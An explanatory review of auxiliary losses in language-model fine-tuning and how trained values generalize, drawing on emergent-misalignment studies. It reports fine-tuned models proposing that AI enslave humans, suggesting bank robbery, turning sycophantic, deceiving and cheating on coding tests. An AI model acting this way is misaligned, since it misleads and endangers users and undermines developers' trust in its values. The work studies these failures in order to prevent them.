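# Auxiliary training objectives and how fine-tuned values generalize

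## What is an auxiliary objective, and when has a trained value generalized?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it to give a model a skill, such as writing code in a company's style, or a disposition, which is a stable tendency in its behavior, such as honesty or flattery. A value is a disposition that ranks outcomes or actions, for example by putting honesty above the user's approval. The training examples are always few compared with the requests the model will later receive, so what matters in practice is its behavior out of distribution, meaning on kinds of input that the fine-tuning data did not contain.

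That behavior is hard to predict from the examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment fine-tuning, but the models learned different values. The models differed only in their earlier training, which used documents about a different written account of how a model should behave for each one. If the fine-tuning examples don't fully determine which values a model learns, something else might. One candidate is an auxiliary objective, or auxiliary loss, which is a second quantity that training minimizes alongside the main one.

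### The main loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, in small steps that lower a loss, a number that measures error. The standard loss is cross-entropy on the next token. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁ to y_T it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})}{T},$$

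which is small when the model gave high probability to each token that in fact came next.

Supervised fine-tuning applies this same loss to example conversations that pair a request with the response the developer wants. Often only the response counts toward the loss. For example, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) mask out the user's turns so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them.

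Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model preferred. A common version, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It measures both probabilities against those under a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward provides little information, often one number for a whole response, whereas supervised fine-tuning provides a target for every token.

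### Adding a second term

An auxiliary objective turns any of these losses into a sum:

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda \cdot L_{\text{aux}}.$$

*Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) gives the general version of the formula, with several auxiliary losses and a non-negative weight for each. The weight λ sets how much the auxiliary objective counts relative to the task. At λ = 0 the formula is plain fine-tuning, while a very large λ can leave the model barely learning the task. Researchers mostly find a workable value by trial and error. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 for one such penalty and kept whichever did best in each of their nine setups.

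The main loss uses the fine-tuning examples. The auxiliary loss can use the same examples, separate data, or quantities that are not text. In one experiment in *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, the main loss used a dataset of harmful medical advice, and the auxiliary losses used about 300 separate examples of good behavior. One variant compared the model's output probabilities on those examples with the reference model's. Another compared the two models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. A third applied cross-entropy again, which is nearly the same as adding those examples to the training data.

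The main families of auxiliary loss are these:

- A KL penalty grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from the reference model's.
- A consistency loss grows as the model's outputs or activations differ across related prompts, such as one question with and without the user's opinion attached.
- A representation constraint acts on activations directly, for instance by holding them near their old values on chosen inputs.
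- Self-prediction and self-report losses train a model to predict or describe its own activations, outputs or behavior.
- Reconstruction and text-generation losses keep a model practicing at rebuilding or producing text while it learns something else, such as which of two responses people prefer.
- A confidence loss acts on how firm the model's predictions are, for example by favoring its own firm predictions over labels from an unreliable teacher.

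Some rival techniques add no loss term. Inoculation prompting tells the model to show the unwanted trait during training, then drops the instruction at test time. Preventive steering adds a direction for that trait to the activations during training, so that the weights don't have to change to produce it. Concept ablation fine-tuning instead removes the unwanted concept's directions from the activations during training. Riché and colleagues compared all three against a KL penalty, because all four methods are meant to keep a model from learning unwanted traits.

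### Emergent misalignment

Much of the recent interest in that job comes from an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the version published in *Nature*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, including some answers proposing that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples.

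Fine-tuning on data other than code can also produce broad misalignment. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any one field produced broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives the example of a model trained on bad car advice. When a user needed money quickly, the model's first suggestion was to rob a bank.

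Reinforcement learning had the same effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers. Since a reward carries so little information, Wang and colleagues suspect that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features that are often interpretable. One feature that stood out responded most to the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activations of the fine-tuned models made such answers less common. Training the model that had learned insecure code on only about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misaligned answers.

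Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code with two random seeds each. Only two models, both with over 200 billion parameters, showed the effect with both seeds. Domingues and colleagues, who used 13 datasets, found no clear relation with size, and their largest shift was in a 14-billion-parameter model. Differences in training data probably explain part of the disagreement. Across the eight models Domingues and colleagues tested, training on insecure code produced an average score of zero on the original test questions, while training on incorrect financial advice produced 0.18. But the data can't explain all of it, because Schreiber and Goldstein also found the link with size on medical data.

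Schreiber and Goldstein also found that stopping training early avoided misalignment in five of the seven runs where it appeared, and the model still had at least 90% of the skill it was learning. Early stopping is therefore a baseline for every method in this area, and an auxiliary loss that does no better is not worth adding.

### Three outcomes under one name

A claim that some loss "improved generalization" can refer to three different results, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

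Good traits trained in one domain may carry over to others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (OpenAI, June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with health conversations, in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. The other 95% matched the baseline's data. The trained model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by 11.3 percentage points on average. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. On questions of the kind Betley and colleagues used, the gain was only 3.7 points and not statistically significant. The researchers changed the main objective and added no auxiliary term. When they kept beneficial-trait conversations but rewarded generic helpfulness instead, they found no significant gains on the ten evaluations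 they checked.

A trained value may also have generalized if bad behavior learned later stays confined to its domain. To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues took two models, one with the beneficial-trait training and one without, and fine-tuned both on bad medical advice. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, their scores fell by similar amounts, 0.31 with the beneficial-trait training and 0.35 without it. On general alignment questions, the scores fell by 0.07 and 0.46, respectively. Both models learned the bad medical behavior, but it spread much less in the model with the beneficial-trait training. The researchers acknowledge that the other model had not gone through this stage of reinforcement learning at all, so reinforcement learning of any kind might explain the difference.

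Azarbal and colleagues aim for this confinement, as a stand-in for behavior that is useful in one context and harmful outside it. Riché and colleagues object that a method that suppresses all generalization will do very well on such a test, even though developers rarely want such a method.

This is why researchers are interested in selective generalization, where a skill spreads beyond the training data but a disposition does not. Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, on greatest-common-divisor problems. In some of them, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at arithmetic, including remainder problems, which were not in the training data. It also became sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users' stated beliefs when it would otherwise have answered differently. It confirmed wrong answers about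 divisors and other mathematics and, less often, about capital cities and medicine. Selective generalization in this case would mean improving the model's arithmetic without making it sycophantic.

Riché and colleagues applied the same requirement to a stranger pair of traits. They translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French and wanted a model trained on it to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. A learning rate of zero would prevent the misalignment but fail the test, because the model would not learn to answer in French either.

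### When good examples spread too far

A disposition that is good in one setting can be harmful when it spreads to another. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, September 2026) provides strong evidence of this. Every training example in the study was appropriate in its own setting. One dataset covered contexts such as animal breeding, where selection by sex is normal. Another contained recommendations to keep and share research data, and a third contained factual descriptions of violent or risky acts, such as boxing or animals leaping from cliffs. The researchers fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from each dataset, then asked the models about a related human context where the same behavior would be wrong.

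| Tested on | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety, two Qwen models | 6.3–6.9% | 17.0–18.3% |
| Physical safety, two Llama models | 20.9–25.8% | 27.2–31.4% |

The harm stayed mostly local. No model went above 2% on the standard emergent-misalignment questions, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help with privacy, but 50 good examples from the privacy domain brought the rate back to where it started. According to Bakman and colleagues, the failure occurs because the base model has similar activations for the training and test questions, so fine-tuning changes how it handles both.

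This result has two caveats. The researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, and rewording them lowered the rates in the privacy test, though not to the original level. Some of the failures also look more like confusion than bad values. Asked about preventing discrimination in a mentorship program, one fine-tuned model said that sex should affect eligibility only where it bears on such things as "reproductive status", which is a rule for breeding animals misapplied to people. The difference between confusion and bad values may not matter much to a job applicant. An auxiliary loss that made every trained disposition generalize further would make models misapply rules like this more often, unless it also helped them tell contexts apart.

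### How researchers score the tests

Nearly all the misalignment rates above are based on scores from another language model. This judge usually rates each response's alignment from 0 (completely misaligned with human values) to 100 (perfectly aligned), using a prompt that *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduces. It also rates coherence from 0 to 100, using a second prompt. A response counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence, which keeps gibberish out of the count.

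Papers differ on this. Bakman and colleagues reverse the scale and count scores of 70 and up as misaligned. Azarbal and colleagues set the threshold at 80 because the model never scored below that before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that many "misaligned" answers were better described as off topic, garbled, refusals or satire, so they wrote a stricter rubric for 44 prompts and resampled those responses.

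Changing the cut-off affects the rate more than the direction of an effect. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) re-scored 509,453 responses at cut-offs from 20 to 40, and more than 96% of 75 runs showed an effect in the same direction at every cut-off. The choice of questions is a bigger worry. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the well-known 20% rate comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

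The judge model may also be unreliable. Schreiber and Goldstein compared two judge models on 100 responses and found only moderate agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). Even judges that agree with one another can disagree with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 judges and found that on subjective criteria they agreed with one another as much as people do, but their agreement with people reached only 58–66% of the human level. The material was in Indian languages and not about misalignment, so the figure may understate agreement on blatant cases, such as answers that recommend robbing a bank. It is more relevant to sycophancy or subtle dishonesty.

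A single rate also hides what kind of misbehavior changed. Domingues and colleagues score eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and leave out test items from the fine-tuning domain. They express each change as a share of the room left for getting worse,

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}},$$

where r is the rate of the behavior. They test knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following as well, since a model that has merely become less competent can pass for a misaligned one. The usual eight-question rate tracked the overall size of the change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, and the largest gap was most often in deception. An auxiliary loss could bring the headline rate down and leave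 a model about as deceptive as before.

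## Why would an extra loss term change behavior on new inputs?

Many parameter settings fit the same fine-tuning examples equally well but produce different outputs on other inputs. This problem, called underspecification, is the subject of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020). *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that a good fit to the training data cannot guarantee good results out of distribution, and that the designer has to supply more information about the task. An auxiliary loss is one way to supply it.

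Models trained on the same questions with different losses can perform similarly on new questions from that domain but very differently in other domains. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on biology questions using either reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers or self-distillation, which trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that sees extra information, such as a correct solution. Accuracy on new biology questions rose from 30.5% to 51.0% with reinforcement learning and to 52.5% with self-distillation. However, average accuracy across chemistry, materials science, physics and tool use rose by 1.2 points with reinforcement learning and fell by 12.8 points with self-distillation. Each method served as the whole loss in this experiment, not as an added term.

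### A two-feature example

Suppose a model with two weights computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The first feature is 1 if a claim is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 1 if the user believes the claim and −1 if the user doubts it. An output of 1 means the model endorses the claim, and −1 means it rejects it. The developer wants the model to endorse true claims and reject false ones, but the only training input is (1, 1), a true claim that the user believes, with a target of 1. The arithmetic problems that made Azarbal and colleagues' model sycophantic had the same flaw, because every answer a user proposed was correct.

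Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit this example perfectly. Gradient descent from zero raises both weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5), which is also the solution with the smallest weights. For the input (1, −1), which represents a true claim that the user doubts, this model outputs 0.

Now add a consistency loss that penalizes any difference between the outputs on (1, 1) and (1, −1):

$$\big(f(1,1) - f(1,-1)\big)^2 = 4w_2^2.$$

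This is zero only if w₂ = 0, and then the training example requires w₁ = 1. The model with weights (1, 0) outputs 1 on the true claim that the user doubts, as the developer intended.

If the developer instead pairs (1, 1) with (−1, 1), a false claim that the user believes, the penalty becomes 4w₁². Training then leads to the weights (0, 1), which give a completely sycophantic model that outputs −1 on (1, −1).

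The two penalties have the same form but opposite effects because the developer chose different invariances, meaning changes to the input that should not change the output. The weight λ doesn't affect the final answer here because the main loss and the penalty can both reach zero. In a real model, the main loss and the penalty usually conflict, so λ matters too.

A second labeled example, (1, −1) with target 1, would also have led to (1, 0). The consistency loss gives the same result without that label, but only if the developer already knows which feature the model should ignore.

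### The gradient condition

Nobody can solve for the final weights of a large model in this way, but the effect of one small training step is easy to write down. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and training steps in the opposite direction. For a step of size η, the change in the loss on some unseen inputs is approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{new}} \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla L_{\text{new}}, \nabla L_{\text{main}}\rangle - \eta\lambda\,\langle \nabla L_{\text{new}}, \nabla L_{\text{aux}}\rangle.$$

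The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. To first order, the auxiliary term lowers the loss on new inputs only if the gradients of the two have a positive inner product.

The two-feature example satisfies this condition. If the unseen loss is the squared error on (1, −1) with target 1, its gradient at (0.5, 0.5) is (−2, 2). The inner product of this gradient with the helpful penalty's gradient, (0, 4), is 8, and with the harmful penalty's gradient, (4, 0), it is −8.

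A developer usually can't compute the gradient of a loss on inputs that nobody has collected. One substitute is to compare the auxiliary gradient with the main one. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, do this with cosine similarity, which is the inner product rescaled to run from −1 to 1. They illustrate it with a single parameter θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20, both losses push θ upward, so the auxiliary loss helps, but at θ = 5 they push in opposite directions. They use the auxiliary gradient only while the similarity is not negative, and prove that, with small enough steps, training still converges to a local minimum of the main loss.

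In an image-recognition test, networks learned to recognize one class as the main task and a second as the auxiliary task. Gradient similarity was higher for related pairs, such as trimarans and catamarans, than for unrelated ones, such as traffic lights and rock pythons. An unrelated auxiliary class hurt accuracy. The rule for blocking the auxiliary task eventually restored it, but did not start blocking until about step 15,000.

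This rule protects the main loss but not necessarily behavior on new inputs. Halfway to the solution in the two-feature example, at (0.25, 0.25), the gradients of the helpful and harmful penalties both have a similarity of about −0.71 with the main gradient. The rule would switch off both penalties, and training would end at (0.5, 0.5) as before.

When a task is underspecified, many solutions fit the training data, and they can contain quite different values. An auxiliary gradient at right angles to the main one moves the model among these solutions while barely changing the training loss. *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) gives a rule of thumb that a similarity of −1 between the two gradients means the auxiliary task works against the main one, 0 means it has no effect, and 1 means it adds nothing new. The rule is wrong about 0 when the task is underspecified.

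Adhinarta and colleagues measured the more relevant quantity. They estimated the direction that would raise a model's expected reward on held-out problems, using the gradient of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on those problems. They then computed its cosine similarity with each method's gradient on the training problems, before any training had taken place. Separately, they trained the models for 200 steps and tested them. On competitive programming problems they found the following:

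| Model | GRPO similarity | GRPO accuracy change, new problems | Self-distillation similarity | Self-distillation accuracy change, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.121 | +3.7 points | −0.167 | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.070 | +4.9 points | +0.013 | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.422 | +2.6 points | +0.062 | −9.9 points |

The method with the higher similarity did better on every model. But the size of the similarity poorly predicted the size of the gain. Self-distillation harmed Olmo more than any other model, even though its similarity there was slightly positive.

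The mathematics results give a stronger reason for caution. On Qwen3-8B, self-distillation from a copy that reasoned at length had a similarity of about −0.16. Yet accuracy with the model's reasoning mode turned off rose from 19.3% to between 33% and 45%, depending on what the copy was given. The training had taught the model to reason at length even with that mode off. A gradient describes only the next small step, so it may not predict the effect of hundreds of steps.

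Self-distillation gradients were also nearly identical across random seeds, while GRPO's were very noisy. A loss with a target for every token gives a consistent training signal in this sense, but that signal can still push the model in the wrong direction.

### Shared tasks narrow the choice

The older argument for auxiliary losses comes from multitask learning, in which one network learns several tasks through the same internal layers. Caruana's *Multitask Learning* (1997) describes the extra tasks as an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner favor some solutions over others. A network trained on several tasks tends to learn internal features that are useful for all of them.

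One of Caruana's tests used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The network had to rank patients by their risk of death from what doctors knew before admission. Laboratory results from after admission couldn't be inputs, because they wouldn't exist yet for a new patient. Caruana instead trained the network to predict them as extra outputs, and ignored those predictions when using the model. The network's errors fell by 6–12%, although the improvement was statistically significant at only three of the five risk cut-offs he tried.

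Extra outputs might help for reasons unrelated to the information in their targets, such as adding noise to training. To check, Caruana shuffled the extra targets among the training cases, so that each patient got someone else's laboratory results. This kept the extra outputs and their overall distribution but broke their connection to the main task. The benefit disappeared on every problem where he tried this. The same control would be useful for any auxiliary loss that has targets.

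Caruana also constructed a small case of underspecification. One task had two good solutions, A and B, and a second task had A and C. Networks trained on the first task alone were equally likely to reach A or B, but networks trained on both tasks usually reached A for both. In a variant, he changed the first task so that networks strongly favored B. Networks trained on both tasks then usually reached C on the second task, although networks trained on that task alone favored neither A nor C. An auxiliary task can push a model away from a solution the tasks share as well as toward one.

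Two mathematical treatments make the argument more exact. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, supposes that tasks come at random from an "environment" of related tasks and that one set of features suits them all. If a learner trains on m tasks, the number of examples it needs for each is on the order of

$$a + \frac{b}{m},$$

where a is the number it would need if it already had the right features, and b measures how many possible sets of features it must choose from. Suppose a is 100 and b is 10,000, and ignore constant factors. One task alone needs 10,100 examples, two tasks need 5,100 each, and a hundred tasks need only 200 each. Most of the saving comes from having many tasks, whereas an auxiliary loss often adds just one.

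*The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) bounds how far the average error over m tasks, with n examples each, can exceed the best achievable. For typical models, the part of the bound due to learning the shared features shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm), and the part due to learning what is specific to each task in proportion to 1/√n. If the data have d dimensions and there are only K shared features, then with very many tasks the bound is √(K/d) times the bound for learning each task separately. With 10 shared features and 1,000 dimensions, it is one tenth as large. If the data have only about K dimensions, sharing isn't worth the extra computation.

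These results transfer poorly to the values of a fine-tuned language model, for several reasons:

- The guarantees cover new examples of the training tasks, or new tasks from the same environment for which the learner gets some training examples. A model that meets an unfamiliar moral question gets neither.
- A language model has already learned rich features from its original training. Baxter's b may therefore be small by the time fine-tuning starts, leaving little for an auxiliary task to save.
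- Bounds on average error allow the main task to get worse while the auxiliary tasks improve.
- The theory has no good definition of related tasks. Caruana raised this complaint himself, and added that the theory ignores how training proceeds. In his experience, multitask learning often hurt when he stopped training at the wrong time.

Caruana's experiments are probably a better guide than the bounds, because they deal directly with which of several good solutions a network reaches. However, they used tiny networks trained from scratch, while fine-tuning starts from a model that is already strongly biased toward some solutions.

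### The stability of supervised autoencoders

Because guarantees about averages are weak, Le, Patterson and White (2018) sought a different kind of guarantee in *Supervised autoencoders*. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a smaller layer. The paper studies autoencoders that also predict a label, with reconstruction as the auxiliary loss.

Their theorem covers linear networks. The network turns an input x into a hidden layer Fx, then uses one set of weights, W_p, to predict the label and another, W_r, to reconstruct the input:

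$$L = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\Big[L_p(W_pFx_i,\,y_i) + L_r(W_rFx_i,\,x_i)\Big].$$

Here t is the number of training examples. The theorem concerns uniform stability: if someone swaps one training example for another and retrains, the loss on any input should change by no more than a small amount β. Stable learners have similar errors on their training data and on new data from the same source. In the simplest case, where a set of n representative training inputs can exactly rebuild every other input, Le and colleagues' bound is proportional to

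$$\frac{a\,n\,r\,\sigma_p(\sigma_r+\sigma_p)}{c\,t}.$$

The constants σ_p and σ_r limit how quickly the prediction and reconstruction losses can change, and c measures how sharply the reconstruction loss curves. The constant r limits the size of the coefficients used to rebuild inputs, and a relates errors on the representative inputs to errors on the full training set. Most importantly, t is in the denominator, so with ten times as much data, swapping one example matters a tenth as much. Penalizing large weights gives a similar guarantee, but it shrinks all weights indiscriminately and may distort the prediction more than reconstruction does.

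The proof rests on six assumptions. The data and weights are bounded, the reconstruction loss changes at a limited rate and is strongly convex (curved upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount), and any change in the prediction loss is limited by the change in the reconstruction. A small set of training inputs also represents the rest, both in content and in reconstruction error. A deep network that generates text with a softmax output is far outside this setting, because its loss is not convex in its parameters and a few sentences can't be added together to make every other sentence.

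The larger problem is that stability concerns only new data from the same source. In the two-feature example, a learner that always reached the sycophantic weights (0, 1) would be perfectly stable. Adding a reconstruction loss wouldn't rule out those weights either. With one hidden unit that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, every solution that fits the label maps (1, 1) to 1. The decoder can rebuild (1, 1) exactly from that value, so the reconstruction loss is zero whichever feature the model relies on.

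Le and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks, and the results are more encouraging than their theorem. Adding reconstruction raised test accuracy in most comparisons. In one setup, accuracy on a small dataset of spoken vowels rose from 75% to 92%. In a deeper image network, the best results came from weighting reconstruction a hundred times as heavily as prediction. But reconstruction can harm performance, although they state that it never does. On another image test, networks with small hidden layers did worse with reconstruction, and matched those without it only when the hidden layer was about half as wide as the input.

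### A theory of alignment dynamics

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) addresses a case that none of these arguments covers, in which a model that already has one disposition starts to learn another. It defines an alignment score S as the probability that the model produces an aligned response to a random prompt, where "aligned" can mean safe, honest or positive in tone. It then derives an equation for how one step of supervised fine-tuning changes S.

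The full equation sums over every token and includes a kernel, a matrix that describes how much training on one input changes the outputs on another. It becomes much simpler for a single token, if training on that token affects no other and if aligned and misaligned responses use different tokens:

$$\Delta S \propto s(1-s)\Big[(u-v)\cdot q \;-\; s\lVert u\rVert^2 + (1-s)\lVert v\rVert^2\Big].$$

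In this formula, s is the current probability of an aligned response, u and v are the model's token probabilities within its aligned and misaligned responses, and q is the distribution of tokens in the training data. The factor s(1 − s) is largest when the model is equally likely to give an aligned or a misaligned response.

Huang and colleagues call the term with q the driving force. It is positive when the training data resemble the model's aligned responses more than its misaligned ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which opposes whichever disposition is currently dominant. If the training data match the model's own outputs, the two forces cancel and S does not change. If the data are unrelated to alignment, the driving force is close to zero, so the rebound force mostly determines how S changes.

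The rebound is stronger when the dominant responses vary less. The quantity ‖u‖² is 1 if aligned responses always use the same token and 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten. If a model gives aligned responses 90% of the time and its misaligned responses are spread evenly over ten tokens, the rebound force is −0.89 when ‖u‖² is 1 and −0.08 when it is 0.1.

To test this, the researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to refuse harmful requests, using four datasets that ranged from a fixed template to varied styles. They then fine-tuned the models on unsafe responses or ordinary instructions. Models that had learned from narrower data lost their safety faster from the same starting level, even when the later data were ordinary instructions.

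The theory also predicts that a disposition can leave traces even after it appears to be erased. Huang and colleagues trained models on one disposition, reversed it until the score was back near its starting level, then trained on the original data again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the disposition returned. This happened with safety, positive and negative tone, and emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues' repair of a misaligned model with about 120 good examples may therefore be less complete than it appears from the model's answers.

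The experiments used no auxiliary losses, but the equation's general form works with the gradient of any loss. For instance, a KL penalty on the training prompts, with the reference model's probabilities as targets, has the same effect as replacing q with a weighted average of the training data and the reference model's outputs. The main assumption is that the kernel stays roughly stable, which is plausible for short fine-tuning runs but uncertain for industrial ones. Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so their results are consistent with the theory but don't rule out other explanations.

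### Reasons to expect harm

Even a well-chosen auxiliary loss can fail or do damage. For instance, a model may satisfy it only superficially. The weights (0, 0) satisfy both penalties in the two-feature example, and only the main loss rules them out. On inputs where no main loss applies, a language model could satisfy a consistency loss by giving the same bland answer to everything. Le and colleagues note a similar loophole for linear autoencoders, which can copy their input unless the hidden layer is narrower. Self-prediction has a loophole too, since a network can make its activations easier to predict without changing how it behaves.

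The added task may also compete with the main one for capacity. Caruana found that performance often dropped when the shared layer was much smaller than the tasks would have needed separately. Large language models have plenty of parameters, but developers often fine-tune only a small set of added weights, so capacity can still be limited.

An auxiliary loss based on the model's earlier behavior can preserve faults in that behavior. Suppose the two-feature model starts at (0, 0.6), so it already follows the user, and the developer penalizes any change in its output on (1, −1), the true claim that the user doubts. Training then leads to (0.2, 0.8), and the output on that claim is still −0.6. Training that selects among a model's own answers can go further and amplify misalignment, and there is a theorem on when it does so.

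Finally, the extra term can limit learning that the developer wants. The same model starts with an output of 0.6 on the training input, where the target is 1. With λ = 1, a squared penalty on drift at that input leaves the output at 0.8, halfway between its starting value and the target. A penalty like this limits good and bad changes alike unless its data or design distinguishes them.

These arguments lead to different expectations, which experiments can check:

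| Argument | What experiments should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Underspecification | The loss has large effects where the training data leave a trait ambiguous and small ones where they settle it. Changing the invariance can reverse the effect. |
| Gradient condition | Losses whose gradients agree with those of held-out tests help early in training, with less certain effects later. |
| Shared tasks | Related targets help, more tasks help more, and shuffling the targets removes the gain. |
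| Stability | Results vary less when the training sample changes, with no particular gain out of distribution. |
| Alignment dynamics | Dispositions learned from varied responses last longer under later training, and suppressed ones return quickly on re-exposure. |
| Superficial satisfaction | The auxiliary loss falls, but behavior on differently constructed tests does not improve. |
| Competition for capacity | The main task suffers more at high λ and in smaller models or smaller sets of trainable weights. |
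| Preserved faults | The same loss helps a well-behaved starting model and entrenches the problems of a misaligned one. |
| Blocked learning | Unwanted traits and wanted skills both become weaker as λ rises. |

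## Does penalizing drift from the original model keep a narrow lesson from spreading?

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, so an obvious precaution is to penalize the model for changing. The standard tool is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to write responses that people prefer. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, this method maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

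According to Lambert, the first researchers to use the penalty on language models chose a target amount of drift and used a controller that raised the penalty's weight when the model drifted too far and lowered it when the model drifted too little. Some recent training runs omit the penalty. In one that Lambert shows, on the open model OLMo-2-7B, the reward climbed steadily over about a million attempts.

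*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that a larger KL penalty only partly reduced the loss of earlier skills. Averaging the model's weights from before and after training worked much better.

### The effect on one prompt

Take a single prompt and a single next token. Let q be the distribution of that token in the training data, r the reference model's distribution and p the trained model's. With the divergence measured from the reference to the model, the full loss is

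$$L = -\sum_y q(y)\log p(y) + \lambda \sum_y r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{p(y)}.$$

Training can't change r, so minimizing this is the same as minimizing −Σ(q + λr) log p. That is ordinary cross-entropy with a blended target, and the best p is the blend itself, rescaled to sum to 1:

$$p^* = \frac{q + \lambda r}{1+\lambda}.$$

Suppose the training data always give a bad answer (q = 1) that the reference model would give 1% of the time (r = 0.01). With λ = 0.1, the best p is 1.001/1.1, or about 0.91. With λ = 1, it is 1.01/2, or about 0.51. Even with λ = 10, the model would still give the bad answer 10% of the time.

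Measuring the divergence from the model to the reference instead changes these numbers. This direction has no equally simple formula, but solving the same example numerically gives 0.996 at λ = 0.1 and 0.28 at λ = 1, so it constrains the model less at the small weight and more at the large one. The two divergences are nearly equal when p is close to r, so the choice of direction matters most when the model has drifted far. Reinforcement learning normally uses the model-to-reference direction, which *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) calls the de facto standard.

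Weights are also hard to compare between papers because some code averages the divergence over the tokens in a response and some sums it. For a response of 100 tokens, the sum is 100 times as large as the average.

### Which text the penalty covers

A drift penalty computed on the fine-tuning data works against the main loss, so the model ends up between the original model and the one the main loss alone would produce. The penalty therefore limits the lesson itself, and it limits the spread only to the extent that a smaller change on those prompts means a smaller change elsewhere.

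On other prompts, the main loss supplies no target, so p = r is optimal for any λ above zero. The two losses then conflict only because the same parameters produce the outputs on both sets of prompts. This kind of penalty leaves the model freer to learn the lesson, but it protects behavior only on the chosen prompts and on prompts the model treats as similar.

Some studies penalize drift on the fine-tuning data itself. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) does this with harmful data, *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho et al., 2026) with data that carry a hidden trait, and *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) with ordinary tasks. Azarbal et al. and Riché et al. instead penalize drift on separate text.

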